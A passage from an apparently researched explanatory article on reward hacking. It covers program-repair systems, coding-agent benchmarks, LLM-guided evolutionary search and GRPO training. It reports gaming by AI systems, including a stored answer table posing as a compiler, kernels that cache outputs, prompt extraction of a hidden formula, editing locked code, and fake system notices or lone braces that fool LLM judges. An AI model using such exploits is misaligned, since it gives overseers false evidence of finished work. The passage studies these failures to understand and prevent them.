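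If wrong patches greatly outnumber correct ones, a search that tests candidates in no useful order should nearly always return a wrong one. GenProg, the system that produced the empty-list patch, searches almost this way. It scores a candidate by the number of tests it passes, but most of the defects in its benchmark cause only one test to fail, so no partial fix can score between the faulty program and a patch that passes every test. RSRepair, a similar system that searches at random, reportedly needed fewer trials than GenProg to find a patch.

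In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches from these systems. GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs, with 414 patches in all. When Qi and colleagues checked the outputs properly, only 110 of the patches passed the tests, and five, covering two bugs, were correct. Of those 110 patches, 104 had the same effect as deleting one piece of code or inserting one early exit.

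Deletion often worked because only the failing test used a particular feature, so removing the feature removed the failure. One bug in libtiff, an image library, was a badly written check for numbers too large to store. The patches deleted the check, which reopened a security hole that let remote attackers run their own code.

Many of these patches looked complicated but had the same effect as a single deletion. A repair system's search space can therefore be biased towards simple effects, much as a network's weights can, because many different edits produce the same simple change in behaviour.

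To test how well deletion works alone, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove statements, force a condition to always be true or always be false, or make a function return early. It had fewer than 1,700 candidates per bug. Of the 105 bugs, Kali found passing patches for 27 and correct patches for three, while GenProg found passing patches for 18 and correct patches for two. In two of Kali's three successes, the developers had also fixed the bug by deleting an `if` statement, so the simplest candidate is occasionally the intended solution.

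These results fit the volume prediction but are a weak test of it. SPR's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and only three of those patches were also in GenProg's space. Where a space contains no correct patch, V_intended is zero, and any patch the search returns must be an exploit.

Most of GenProg's other 304 patches were accepted because of faults in the grading. Nearly all the libtiff tests checked that the program reported a normal exit but did not check its output. For php, the grading script was written in PHP and ran on the patched interpreter, and the surrounding software could mistake a crash for a pass. Crashing the grader may take less code than deliberately forging its output. Only 29 of GenProg's 196 php patches really passed.

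### Changing the order of the search

Prophet is a better test because its standard search space contains correct patches for 19 of the 69 defects. Long and Rinard kept the candidates and tests the same and changed only the order in which the system tried the candidates.

| Order of testing | Defects for which the first passing patch was correct |
|---|---|
| Random | 7 of 19 |
| Most suspicious statement first | 8 of 19 |
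| Hand-written rules (SPR) | 11 of 19 |
| Learned ranking (Prophet) | 15 of 19 |

For five of the 19 defects, every patch that passed was correct, so the search order could not lead to a wrong one. Among the other 14, the first passing patch was correct for ten under Prophet's ranking, six under SPR's, and three when the system started with the most suspicious statement. Long and Rinard ran the random order with only one seed, so its score of 7 is less certain.

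Prophet learned its ranking from 777 human-written patches from eight open-source projects. When Prophet repaired one of these projects, Long and Rinard left that project's patches out of the training data. The ranking depends partly on how a patch uses the variables in the surrounding code. Without this information, Prophet's score fell from 15 to 10. In the PHP example, Prophet ranked the wrong patch lower because it inserted a return just before a later assignment. Prophet also gives a low rank to patches that only delete code, since successful human patches seldom do that.

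Counting every patch equally therefore fails to predict Prophet's result. The volume proposal can still fit the result if patches are weighted by the probabilities from Prophet's model. This is a prediction only if someone fixes the probabilities before seeing which patches pass, as Long and Rinard did by training on other programs. Choosing them afterwards could make the proposal fit any outcome.

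On average, the first correct candidate was about 12% of the way down Prophet's ranked list, and a typical list had tens of thousands of entries. Prophet still needed the tests to eliminate the wrong candidates ranked above the correct one, which could number in the thousands.

Better ranking also matters less when the tests are strong. Long and Rinard calculated how many defects would get a correct patch if a developer read up to ten passing patches for each. For the programs other than php, the number was five in Prophet's order and an expected 2.1 in random order. For php, the figures were 11 and 10.4. As in the worked example with a million programs, strong tests and a good sampler can partly substitute for each other.

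### Why larger search spaces produced fewer repairs

A larger search space contains correct patches for more defects, but both systems repaired the most defects in the standard configuration. The table shows what happened to the defects that had a correct patch in Prophet's search space.

| Prophet's search space | Defects with a correct patch in the space | Correct patch passes first | Wrong patch passes first | Nothing passes in 12 hours |
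|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 statements | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| 200 statements, both extensions | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| 2,000 statements | 20 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| 2,000 statements, both extensions | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 |

The extensions enlarged the search space mainly by adding exploits. For the programs other than php, allowing more kinds of comparison raised the number of passing patches from 2,564 to 10,968, while the number of correct ones fell from seven to six. This made the correct patch more likely to have a wrong one ahead of it in the queue. Allowing changes to 2,000 statements mostly added candidates that failed the tests. These do not affect the ratio of exploits to correct patches, but they take time to check, so Prophet more often reached its time limit before it found anything.

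Weak tests also waste time, because a system can discard a candidate as soon as one test fails but has to run the whole suite on a wrong patch that passes every test.

### What stronger tests do

For a fixed list of candidate patches, adding tests can only reduce the number that pass. Adding tests leads to more correct repairs only if the search can reach a correct patch. Qi and colleagues fixed GenProg's grading, added tests that exposed its wrong patches, and reran GenProg. It produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all wrong. When they added tests against these too, GenProg produced no patches. The stronger tests had removed the exploits, but GenProg could reach almost no correct patches.

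Extra tests can also reject correct patches. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software issues for coding agents (language models that write, run and revise code). Wu and colleagues discuss SWE-ABS, a project that strengthened the benchmark's tests. The SWE-ABS developers found that their new tests for 53 of the issues depended on details of the reference solution, and they revised or removed those tests. The remaining tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 submissions that had passed before, about one in five.

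That is a much smaller share of failures than in the older counts. Wu and colleagues cite 1,988 passing patches from a system called PraPR, of which 1,905 were wrong. The benchmarks and standards of correctness differ, so the figures do not measure progress directly. They also count different things, because a coding agent's possible patches cannot be listed and the SWE-bench figures instead describe what agents tend to write. A language model trained on a great deal of human code samples patches much better than a method that gives every edit in a list equal weight.

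Using tests to guide revisions can increase the number of exploits along with the number of correct solutions. In another experiment that Wu and colleagues review, a system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote patches for 449 tasks and checked them against visible tests that a separate tool had generated. At first, 229 patches passed the visible tests, but 50 of those failed the hidden tests. After the system revised its patches in response to the visible tests, 251 passed them and 64 of those failed the hidden tests. The number that passed both sets rose by 8, from 179 to 187, while the number that passed only the visible tests rose by 14.

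### SpecBench and larger programs

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the same problem in agents that build whole programs. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, with a reference solution of 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel, with one of 110,000 lines. Each agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, which mostly check one feature at a time. Hidden tests combine the features in ways the specification requires. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. The benchmark subtracts the pass rate on the hidden tests from the pass rate on the visible ones.

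The agents used models that were current in early 2026, including GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all scored very high on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely, and weaker models generally had larger gaps between the two. The gap also grew with the size of the reference program. At the 90th percentile, it increased by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. However, size does not predict the gap well for an individual run (R² = 0.21).

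Zhao and colleagues call this difference the reward hacking gap, but it also includes cases where an agent simply failed to finish a difficult job. Deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database, for example, passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Since the hidden tests are harder, an honest programmer of limited ability would also show a gap.

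Zhao and colleagues ran the hidden tests on a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, independently of SpecBench. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It handled valid programs well but accepted many invalid ones, which the test suite used in its development had not covered.

The clearest exploit also involved a C compiler. An agent used an existing compiler to work out the answers to the visible tests, then stored them in a 2,900-line table instead of translating programs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search kept the table because it scored higher, so the ratio of volumes no longer mattered once the exploit had been found.

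The table was shorter than the compiler partly because there were only 46 visible tests, at about 63 lines per test. At that rate, a table for 900 tests would take about 57,000 lines, more than the 50,000-line reference compiler. But if the agent has access to the tests, a short script could copy the answers from them, so the exploit could still have a short description.

Longer searches did not reliably close the gap. In the same group's earlier experiment on speeding up GPU code, the share of tasks with an apparent improvement but no real one rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. These agents kept building on their highest-scoring versions, unlike a random search that stops at the first version that passes.

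Zhao and colleagues also gave the agents visible tests that combined features, while leaving the hidden tests unchanged. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 for a database, grew by 25 points for the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. They suggest that the extra tests help when an agent can build the required program but lacks the feedback to do so. More tests can widen the gap when combining the features is too difficult for the agent.

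## Evolutionary search and how often mutation produces a solution

The agents in the GPU experiment kept revising their highest-scoring programs, so their search was a simple form of evolution. Random search draws each candidate from the whole space, but evolutionary search makes small changes to earlier candidates, so its chance of finding an exploit depends on how often such a change produces one. Biologists have worked out much of the mathematics of this for molecules.

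### Genotypes and phenotypes

A genotype is the information that evolution copies and alters, such as an RNA sequence, a program's text or the numbers in a robot's controller. The phenotype is what the genotype produces, such as the shape an RNA molecule folds into or the way the robot moves. Mutation changes the genotype, and selection acts on the phenotype that results. A mutation is neutral if it leaves the phenotype unchanged. The phenotype frequency is the share of all genotypes that produce a given phenotype, which is the phenotype's volume when every genotype is equally likely.

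These frequencies can be very unequal. The 1.1 trillion or so RNA sequences of 20 letters fold into only 11,219 shapes. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* estimates that the most frequent of these shapes is 10 orders of magnitude more common than the least frequent, and that the difference is more than 50 orders of magnitude for sequences of 100 letters. The common shapes tend to be simple, which is consistent with the simplicity-bias bound. Sampling sequences at random also predicts well how often each shape occurs in nature, although it ignores natural selection.

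### The arrival of the frequent

A fitter phenotype can only win if it appears. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, calculate how long that takes. In their model, N individuals each carry a genotype of L letters, and each letter mutates with probability μ when an individual reproduces. Everyone starts with the same phenotype. If a share φ of the mutations from that phenotype produce a new phenotype p, then about N × L × μ × φ individuals with p arise in each generation. The number of generations until p has appeared with probability α is

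T(α) = −ln(1 − α) / (N × L × μ × φ).

For the median time, α is one half and the numerator is 0.69. The formula assumes the population is spread over many genotypes. If mutations are rare and the population is large, nearly all individuals have the same genotype, and adding copies of it does not speed up the search. In that case, Schaper and Louis replace N with roughly the number of single-letter changes to a genotype, multiplied by the share of mutations that are neutral.

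Suppose a population has 1,000 programs of 100 letters each, and each letter has a 1 in 10,000 chance of mutating per generation, which gives about ten mutations in total each generation. If one mutation in a thousand produces an exploit and one in a million produces the intended solution, the median wait is 69 generations for the exploit and 69,000 for the solution.

A new phenotype can still die out by chance while it is rare. In standard population genetics, a mutant with a 10% reproductive advantage has about a one in six chance of surviving this stage. The first surviving exploit therefore appears after about 570 generations on average, and its descendants take over in another hundred or so. The odds that the exploit establishes itself first are roughly

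(φ_exploit × survival chance of exploit) / (φ_intended × survival chance of intended solution).

If the intended solution has a 50% advantage, its survival chance is about 58%, and the odds still favor the exploit by 300 to 1. Raising the advantage further would hardly help, because a survival chance cannot exceed 100%. In this example, no score could shift the odds by more than a factor of about six.

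If mutations of the exploit can produce the intended solution, it will eventually appear and take over. Otherwise, the population may stay with the exploit.

Schaper and Louis tested the formula on the 20-letter RNA sequences. They started with 100 individuals that had the third most common shape and let them mutate for two billion generations. The most frequent alternatives took about 1,000 generations to appear, but more than 42% of the shapes that a single mutation could produce never appeared. Finding all of them would have taken an estimated 10^13 generations or more. Shapes took longer to appear than the formula predicted because similar genotypes tend to have similar mutants, but a single correction factor made the formula fit all the shapes.

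Frequency in the whole space only roughly predicted frequency near the starting point. Single mutations from the starting shape could not produce 2,580 of the other shapes, including some that were common overall. Search from a particular starting program may therefore fail to reach an exploit with a large volume.

In a second simulation, 1,000 individuals with 12-letter sequences could evolve towards either of two fitter shapes. About 6.7% of mutations led to the first shape and 0.15% to the second, and no single mutation led from the first to the second. The first shape was much more likely to take over, even when the second was much fitter. When mutations were rare, the population stayed on one genotype long enough to produce the first shape many times in quick succession. These bursts made it more likely to take over than the simple odds above imply.

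*Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports a similar effect in biomorphs, the computer-drawn creatures that Richard Dawkins used to illustrate evolution.

### Survival of the flattest

Common phenotypes also tend to be more robust, meaning that more of their mutations are neutral, which gives them an advantage even when the rarer phenotype is already present. Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, studied this by evolving 40 pairs of populations of self-copying computer programs from 40 ancestors, with a mutation rate four times higher in one population of each pair. In 12 pairs, the program that came to dominate at the lower mutation rate copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When these programs competed at a range of mutation rates, the slower one won in all 12 pairs once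 the rate was high enough.

Suppose one program copies itself 1.5 times as fast as another, but 80% of its mutations are fatal, compared with 40% for the slower program. With an average of U mutations per copy, the share of copies without a fatal mutation is e^(−0.8U) for the fast program and e^(−0.4U) for the slow one. The slow program therefore leaves more working copies once U exceeds about 1. Wilke and Adami (2003) explain that at high mutation rates, selection acts on whole groups of related genotypes. A population can therefore raise its average fitness by becoming more robust to mutation, even if individuals replicate more slowly.

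Schaper and Louis distinguish survival of the flattest from the arrival of the frequent. Survival of the flattest occurs when mutation and selection are in balance, which biologists can describe with a quantity that combines fitness and volume, much like the free energy described earlier. The arrival of the frequent occurs before the search reaches this balance, because the rarer phenotype has not yet appeared. Lowering the mutation rate therefore weakens survival of the flattest but lengthens the wait for rare phenotypes.

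### Density and accessibility

Langdon and Poli (1998), in *Why Ants Are Hard*, compared evolution with random search on the artificial ant problem, a standard test for genetic programming (evolution applied to computer programs). The program must steer a simulated ant along a broken trail of food by moving forward, turning left or right, and checking for food ahead. Langdon and Poli enumerated short programs and sampled longer ones at random, and found that the share that solved the problem changed only slowly with length. Genetic programming and hill climbing, which keeps any change that does not lower the score, were not much better than random search. The landscape had many local peaks, and the parts of a solution often scored no better than average until they were assembled, so the score gave evolution little guidance. On a problem like this, the share of programs that solve it is a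 good guide to how long the search will take.

On other problems, the density of solutions is almost useless for predicting whether search will find one. Smith, Husbands and O'Shea, in *Characterising Fitness Landscapes Through Evolvability*, cite a robot-control task in which fewer than one random controller in a million reached half the maximum score, yet ordinary optimisation reached that level fairly easily. They therefore measure how accessible better solutions are. They collect many solutions with about the same score, mutate them, and record the offspring's average score and the share that score at least as well as their parents. Repeating this at higher scores shows where a search is likely to get stuck.

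One test compared three landscapes with the same two peaks, one lower than the other. At the height of the lower peak, about 40% of mutations were harmless when the peaks were separate, over 60% when a narrow neutral path joined them, and over 90% when a broad plateau did. Another test varied the number of neutral mutations in artificial landscapes with 25 interacting genes. At a score of 0.6, about 37% of mutations were harmless in the most neutral landscape and 13% in the landscape without added neutrality, although a standard measure of ruggedness was the same for both.

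The method also worked on samples collected by a simple hill climber, which is useful when random sampling almost never finds a good solution. But if the sample has to include solutions near the optimum, collecting it amounts to solving the problem. None of these landscapes contained exploits. Applying the method to exploits would require counting separately, at each score, how often mutations lead to an exploit and how often they lead to a legitimate improvement.

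### Common, nearby or better paid?

An evolutionary search may find an exploit because exploits are common, because one lies near the starting population, or because it scores higher than the intended solution. The anecdotes Lehman and colleagues collected rarely contain enough information to distinguish these explanations.

**Spinning robots.** Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. The textbook solution steers with small corrections to the left and right, but many robots approached the light by spinning in loops. In this case, Lehman and colleagues do report relative volumes. Spinning takes up an extremely large part of the genetic space, while the textbook solution needs a delicate balance and takes up very little. But spinning also worked at higher motor speeds and got stuck in corners less often, so it also had an advantage in score. It was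 a legitimate solution too, since the robots reached the light.

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten seconds. They became tall and rigid and fell over instead of walking. Designs that fall were probably more common than designs that walk, because falling needs no coordinated movement. Falling was probably also easy to reach by small steps, since a slightly taller creature gains slightly more speed from its fall. The role of reward is unclear without a good walker's score for comparison. Letting the creatures settle before scoring them removed the exploit.

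Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. They applied forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory, and the simulator sometimes recorded a force of zero. Under the discovery-time formula, finding the exploit this early suggests that it was common near the starting population. The exploit also earned a perfect score, so selection would have favoured it even if it had been rare.

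A team at the University of Freiburg evolved a neural network to play the Atari game Q\*bert. The network found a sequence of moves that made the platforms blink and the points accumulate without limit, raising the record from about 24,000 to nearly a million. *Back to Basics* (2018) reports average scores of 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 for three five-hour runs. The exploit failed in 22 of 30 evaluations of the same network. It therefore appears to have been hard to find and unreliable, but it scored about 40 times the previous record when it worked, so its high reward is the most plausible explanation for why the search selected it.

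These cases do not show how often search finds an exploit, because Lehman and colleagues chose their "greatest hits" from 90 submissions and nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened. The call for surprising stories also favoured exploits that the experimenters had not anticipated. The sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), has the same limitation. It contains 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented.

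### Evolution with a language model

Recent systems use a language model to produce the mutations. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, keeps a population of programs and gives some of the better ones to a language model, which writes altered versions. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, runs and scores each new program. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It improved on the best known solutions to several, but they also observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon".

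Some exploits arose because an evaluator used a finite check for a condition that has to hold everywhere. For example, if it tests whether a function is positive only at certain points, the function can pass while being negative between them. Another exploit arose in a game where the evolved programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function. They could pay to ask simple questions of a cheap language model that knew the function and had been told not to reveal it. Some phrasings made the model reveal the formula anyway, and the best programs came to specialise in extracting it quickly. Georgiev and colleagues fixed this by restricting the model's answers to yes or no.

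A general rule and a narrower one can also receive the same score. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the prompt asked for a construction that worked on square grids of every size n, but the evaluator tested only perfect-square values of n. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares, but one of them gave inconsistent results for other sizes, where the best construction is slightly different. As in the coin game, the more general rule would not have scored higher.

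Sakana AI, a Japanese company, used evolutionary search to speed up CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. Its first release, the AI CUDA Engineer, included exploits. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) describes kernels that achieved false speedups of 50 to 120 times, for example by storing the outputs for particular inputs. *EvoEngineer* (2025) re-tested the released kernels and found 22 successful tasks and a median speedup of 0.82, which means the kernels were typically slower than the code they replaced. The original figures were 63 and 1.13, but they came from closed-source scripts and are not strictly comparable.

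*EvoEngineer* repeated the search with the loophole closed and got a median speedup of 1.10. The search could therefore find genuine improvements, but they gave far smaller speedups than the exploits. Sakana's follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), introduced a stricter benchmark and added language models that check kernels for errors.

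An exploit can also be a very small change to a legitimate program. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules that decide which items a language model should keep in a limited memory. Two evolved programs returned every item instead of only the most important ones, and the evaluator did not check whether the result fitted the memory budget. Removing the step that shortens the list produces this exploit, so almost any legitimate program was one small change away from it. The exploit also scored well, because a model performs better when it keeps every item.

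In a second failure, the search gained a false score by changing code that was supposed to be locked. The software did not enforce the lock, and its standard prompt did not specify which code the language model could change.

### How one exploit spreads

Independent sampling produces exploits at a constant rate, but in an evolutionary search they can multiply. Suppose one in 1,000 mutations of an honest program creates an exploit, and 40% of the mutated copies of an exploit still contain it. If the search uses only top scorers as parents, the share of exploits among new candidates rises from 0.1% to 40% once the exploit has the top score.

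*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports that three of the five scorers it examined accepted programs that skipped most of the task. In the worst run of a scheduling task, the 69 highest-ranked distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the exploit's score. On another task, PRISM, choosing the best candidate without a filter would have selected a degenerate program under all three search methods compared, so the PRISM exploits are less likely to have depended on one search method.

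With exploits removed and computing costs matched, evolutionary search was better than independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. It was better by 23% to 28% in the other three, which all involved the same geometry problem.

If developers remove exploits only at the end of an evolutionary search, the search may already have spent most of its effort varying them. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, a system in which a separate agent inspects each program after scoring and excludes suspected exploits from the pool of parents. This keeps detected exploits from spreading, but any that the agent misses can still multiply.

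### What a language model makes common

With ordinary random mutation, φ depends on how many small changes to a program's text have a given effect. With a language model, φ is the probability that the model writes such a change given the parent program and the prompt, so even a long exploit can be common. One AlphaEvolve user quoted in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) said the system had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. In Python, this can be as short as `class L(list): __len__ = lambda s: 999`. Choosing each of those 38 characters at random from a set of 95 would produce this line about once in 10^75 attempts, but a language model trained on a lot of Python can write it easily.

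Intended solutions become more common for the same reason. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples from its language model, while its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions from smaller models. Georgiev and colleagues also suggest that searching through programs favours simple and structured objects, since many elegant constructions have short code and messy ones often don't. The language model's knowledge resembles Prophet's learned ranking of patches, but it includes tricks for fooling evaluators as well as sound programming.

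The prompt also changes the frequencies. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve looked for small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a grid of q² points that have a certain geometric property. Without a hint, it removed only about q log q points from the grid. With a hint in the prompt that about q^(3/2) points could be removed, it immediately found constructions of that order. For q near 10,000, that is about a million points instead of 92,000, ignoring constant factors. The evaluator was the same, so the hint must have changed which programs the language model tended to write.

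A prompt can also help people find loopholes before the search begins. The AlphaEvolve team gave a separate "critique agent" a list of known patterns that lead to reward hacking, and the agent identified common problems in users' evaluators. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, exploits still often emerged during the search.

Developers can estimate some of these frequencies in advance by asking the language model for many mutations of the starting program and counting the exploits. If they find none in 3,000, the true rate could still be nearly one in 1,000, which is high enough for a search of several thousand candidates to find an exploit. The estimate applies only to the starting program. As the search selects new parents and adds them to the prompt, exploits that were rare at first can become much more likely.

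## Reinforcement learning that starts from a trained language model

The volume of each kind of solution matters when a search starts from random weights, because the search could begin anywhere. Reinforcement learning of a language model starts from one particular setting of the weights, produced by earlier training on a huge amount of text. The solution it finds depends largely on what the model already tends to write.

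The search space is now the set of responses the model could write, weighted by how likely the starting policy is to produce each one. An exploit's share of this space is its propensity, the probability that the starting policy produces it. Developers can estimate propensity by sampling a few thousand responses and counting those that use the exploit, which is much easier than measuring the volume of a region of weights.

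A simple exploit can have a very low propensity. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied 14 kinds of worthless answer to mathematics problems, including a single opening brace and the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. All have very short descriptions, but a small language model gave one of them in only 19 of 174,760 responses. A model trained on human text rarely answers a mathematics problem with a brace because people rarely do.

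### How GRPO changes a policy

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a common method for this kind of training. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a probability. GRPO adjusts those probabilities in rounds:

1. The current policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, for example eight.
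2. A grader gives each response a reward, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the response's advantage.
4. Gradient steps make the tokens in responses with a positive advantage more likely and those in responses with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%, before the policy writes new responses.
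5. The updated policy writes a new group of responses, and the process repeats.

Some versions also penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. When rewards are pass/fail and a share q of the group passes, each pass has an advantage of √((1 − q)/q) and each failure has an advantage of −√(q/(1 − q)).

| Passes in a group of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
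| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When all eight responses fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt gives the policy no training signal. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a reason ordinary training makes little progress on the hardest problems. But if seven attempts at the intended solution fail and the grader accepts one exploit, the exploit gets the largest advantage in the table.

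*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) shows that, leaving aside clipping and other details, GRPO makes a feature of the responses more common if it appears in a larger share of a group's passes than of its failures. An exploit therefore has to pass more often than the other responses to become more common. Suppose four of the eight responses use an exploit and one of the four passes, while one of the four honest responses also passes. The exploit then accounts for half of the passes and half of the failures, so training on this group makes it neither more nor less common.

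### Does training only reweight what the model already does?

A behaviour that the policy never samples cannot earn a reward. Propensity therefore predicts best if reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a model does things it could already do. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k responses is correct. A model that has only become more reliable will improve at k = 1 but not at large k.

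*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models (the same models before reinforcement learning) overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In another run, accuracy with one attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

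Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores at large k, so Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For most of these problems, the base model had reached at least one correct answer by valid reasoning. It also gave high probability to the trained model's responses. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

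Several 2026 studies report exceptions. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* describes a small model that had learned to rewrite strings one rule at a time. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for reducing long strings to a target symbol within 256 tokens. Solving the hardest problems one rule at a time would have exceeded that limit, so the model had to combine several rules into one valid shortcut. Before reinforcement learning, it solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

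Abdulsalam and colleagues got a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, to simplify logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long for a step-by-step solution, with 16 attempts at each. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved them even with 1,024 attempts. The researchers conclude that training assembled new procedures from steps the model already knew.

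The evidence from models that use tools is weaker. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 100 questions in which the result of one search determined what to search for next. With 64 attempts per question, the agent trained with reinforcement learning solved five questions that the base model did not, and missed one that the base model solved. This difference is small enough to be due to chance. *KARL* (2026) reports that an agent did better with two attempts after training than its base model did with 16. However, the base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments often needed far more than 16 attempts to match the trained models.

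A large improvement may come from a few changed choices. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write solutions to competition problems, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the accuracy gained in training. Just making the base model start with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain.

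*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes amplifying rare but reachable behaviours from discovering behaviours that require a change in how the model generates its attempts. Amplification is enough for a one-token exploit such as a brace. A long exploit might instead develop from steps the policy already takes separately, as the shortcuts did in the string experiment. In that case, counting complete exploits in samples from the starting policy would underestimate the risk.

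As with sampled mutations, a count of zero does not rule out an exploit. A behaviour that appears once in 10,000 responses would appear about eight times in a training run that samples 76,800 responses, even if training never made it more likely.

### A preference for nearby solutions

Reinforcement learning also tends to settle on solutions close to the starting policy. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy given answers. They trained a language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. When both methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's older abilities. It also changed the model's behaviour less, as measured by KL divergence, although the training did not penalise change.

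To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the chemistry questions. The two that learned from the model's own responses stayed closer to the starting policy than the two that learned from outside examples. Whether a method also learned from wrong answers made little difference.

For pass/fail rewards, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the always-passing policy closest to the starting policy is the starting policy with all its failing responses removed. The remaining responses keep their relative odds. If the starting policy gives the correct answer 10% of the time, an accepted exploit 1% of the time, and otherwise fails, the closest always-passing policy gives the correct answer 10 times in 11 and the exploit once. This is the guess-and-check formula with propensities in place of volumes.

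Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, converge to the closest such policy under certain conditions. One condition is that the policies the model can represent form a convex set, which is not generally true of neural networks. In practice, the model can end up using an exploit every time. One likely reason is that a brace is the same on every problem while the correct answer changes, so rewarding the brace on one prompt also makes it more likely on others.

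### Propensity times acceptance

An exploit earns rewards only when the policy produces it and the grader accepts it. With N responses per training step, its exposure is

N × propensity × acceptance rate,

which is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training. Here are three exploits in a run with 256 responses per step.

| Exploit | Propensity | Acceptance rate | Rewarded exploits per step |
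|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 20% | 2.0 |
| B | 1.2% | 90% | 2.8 |
| C | 0.3% | 95% | 0.7 |

B has the highest exposure, although it ranks second to C when only the grader is tested and second to A when only the model's habits are considered. Someone who checked just one of these measures would therefore worry more about C or A than about B.

Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure predicts which exploit a policy adopts first. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. In each run, a language model judged the policy's answer against a reference answer, and its verdict was the only reward. A separate rule-based checker identified which answers were actually correct but did not affect training.

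The 14 exploits also included random characters, the single word "True", a fake system notice, and a statement that advanced analysis had shown the answer to be correct. Lyu and colleagues measured how often each judge accepted each exploit on 471 problems. Acceptance rates varied widely among the seven judges, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 35 billion weights. One judge accepted each exploit on at most 0.4% of problems. Another, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted a lone brace on 84.7% of problems and almost nothing else.

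The original model produced the exploits too rarely for them to have much effect, so Lyu and colleagues raised their propensities. They fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with exploits. Each exploit made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these shares across three starting policies, so every exploit had each share once, whatever its acceptance rate. They then measured the propensities from 4,000 responses per policy on each set of problems, and recorded every exposure before reinforcement learning.

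There were 36 main runs, each with 300 steps of 256 responses:

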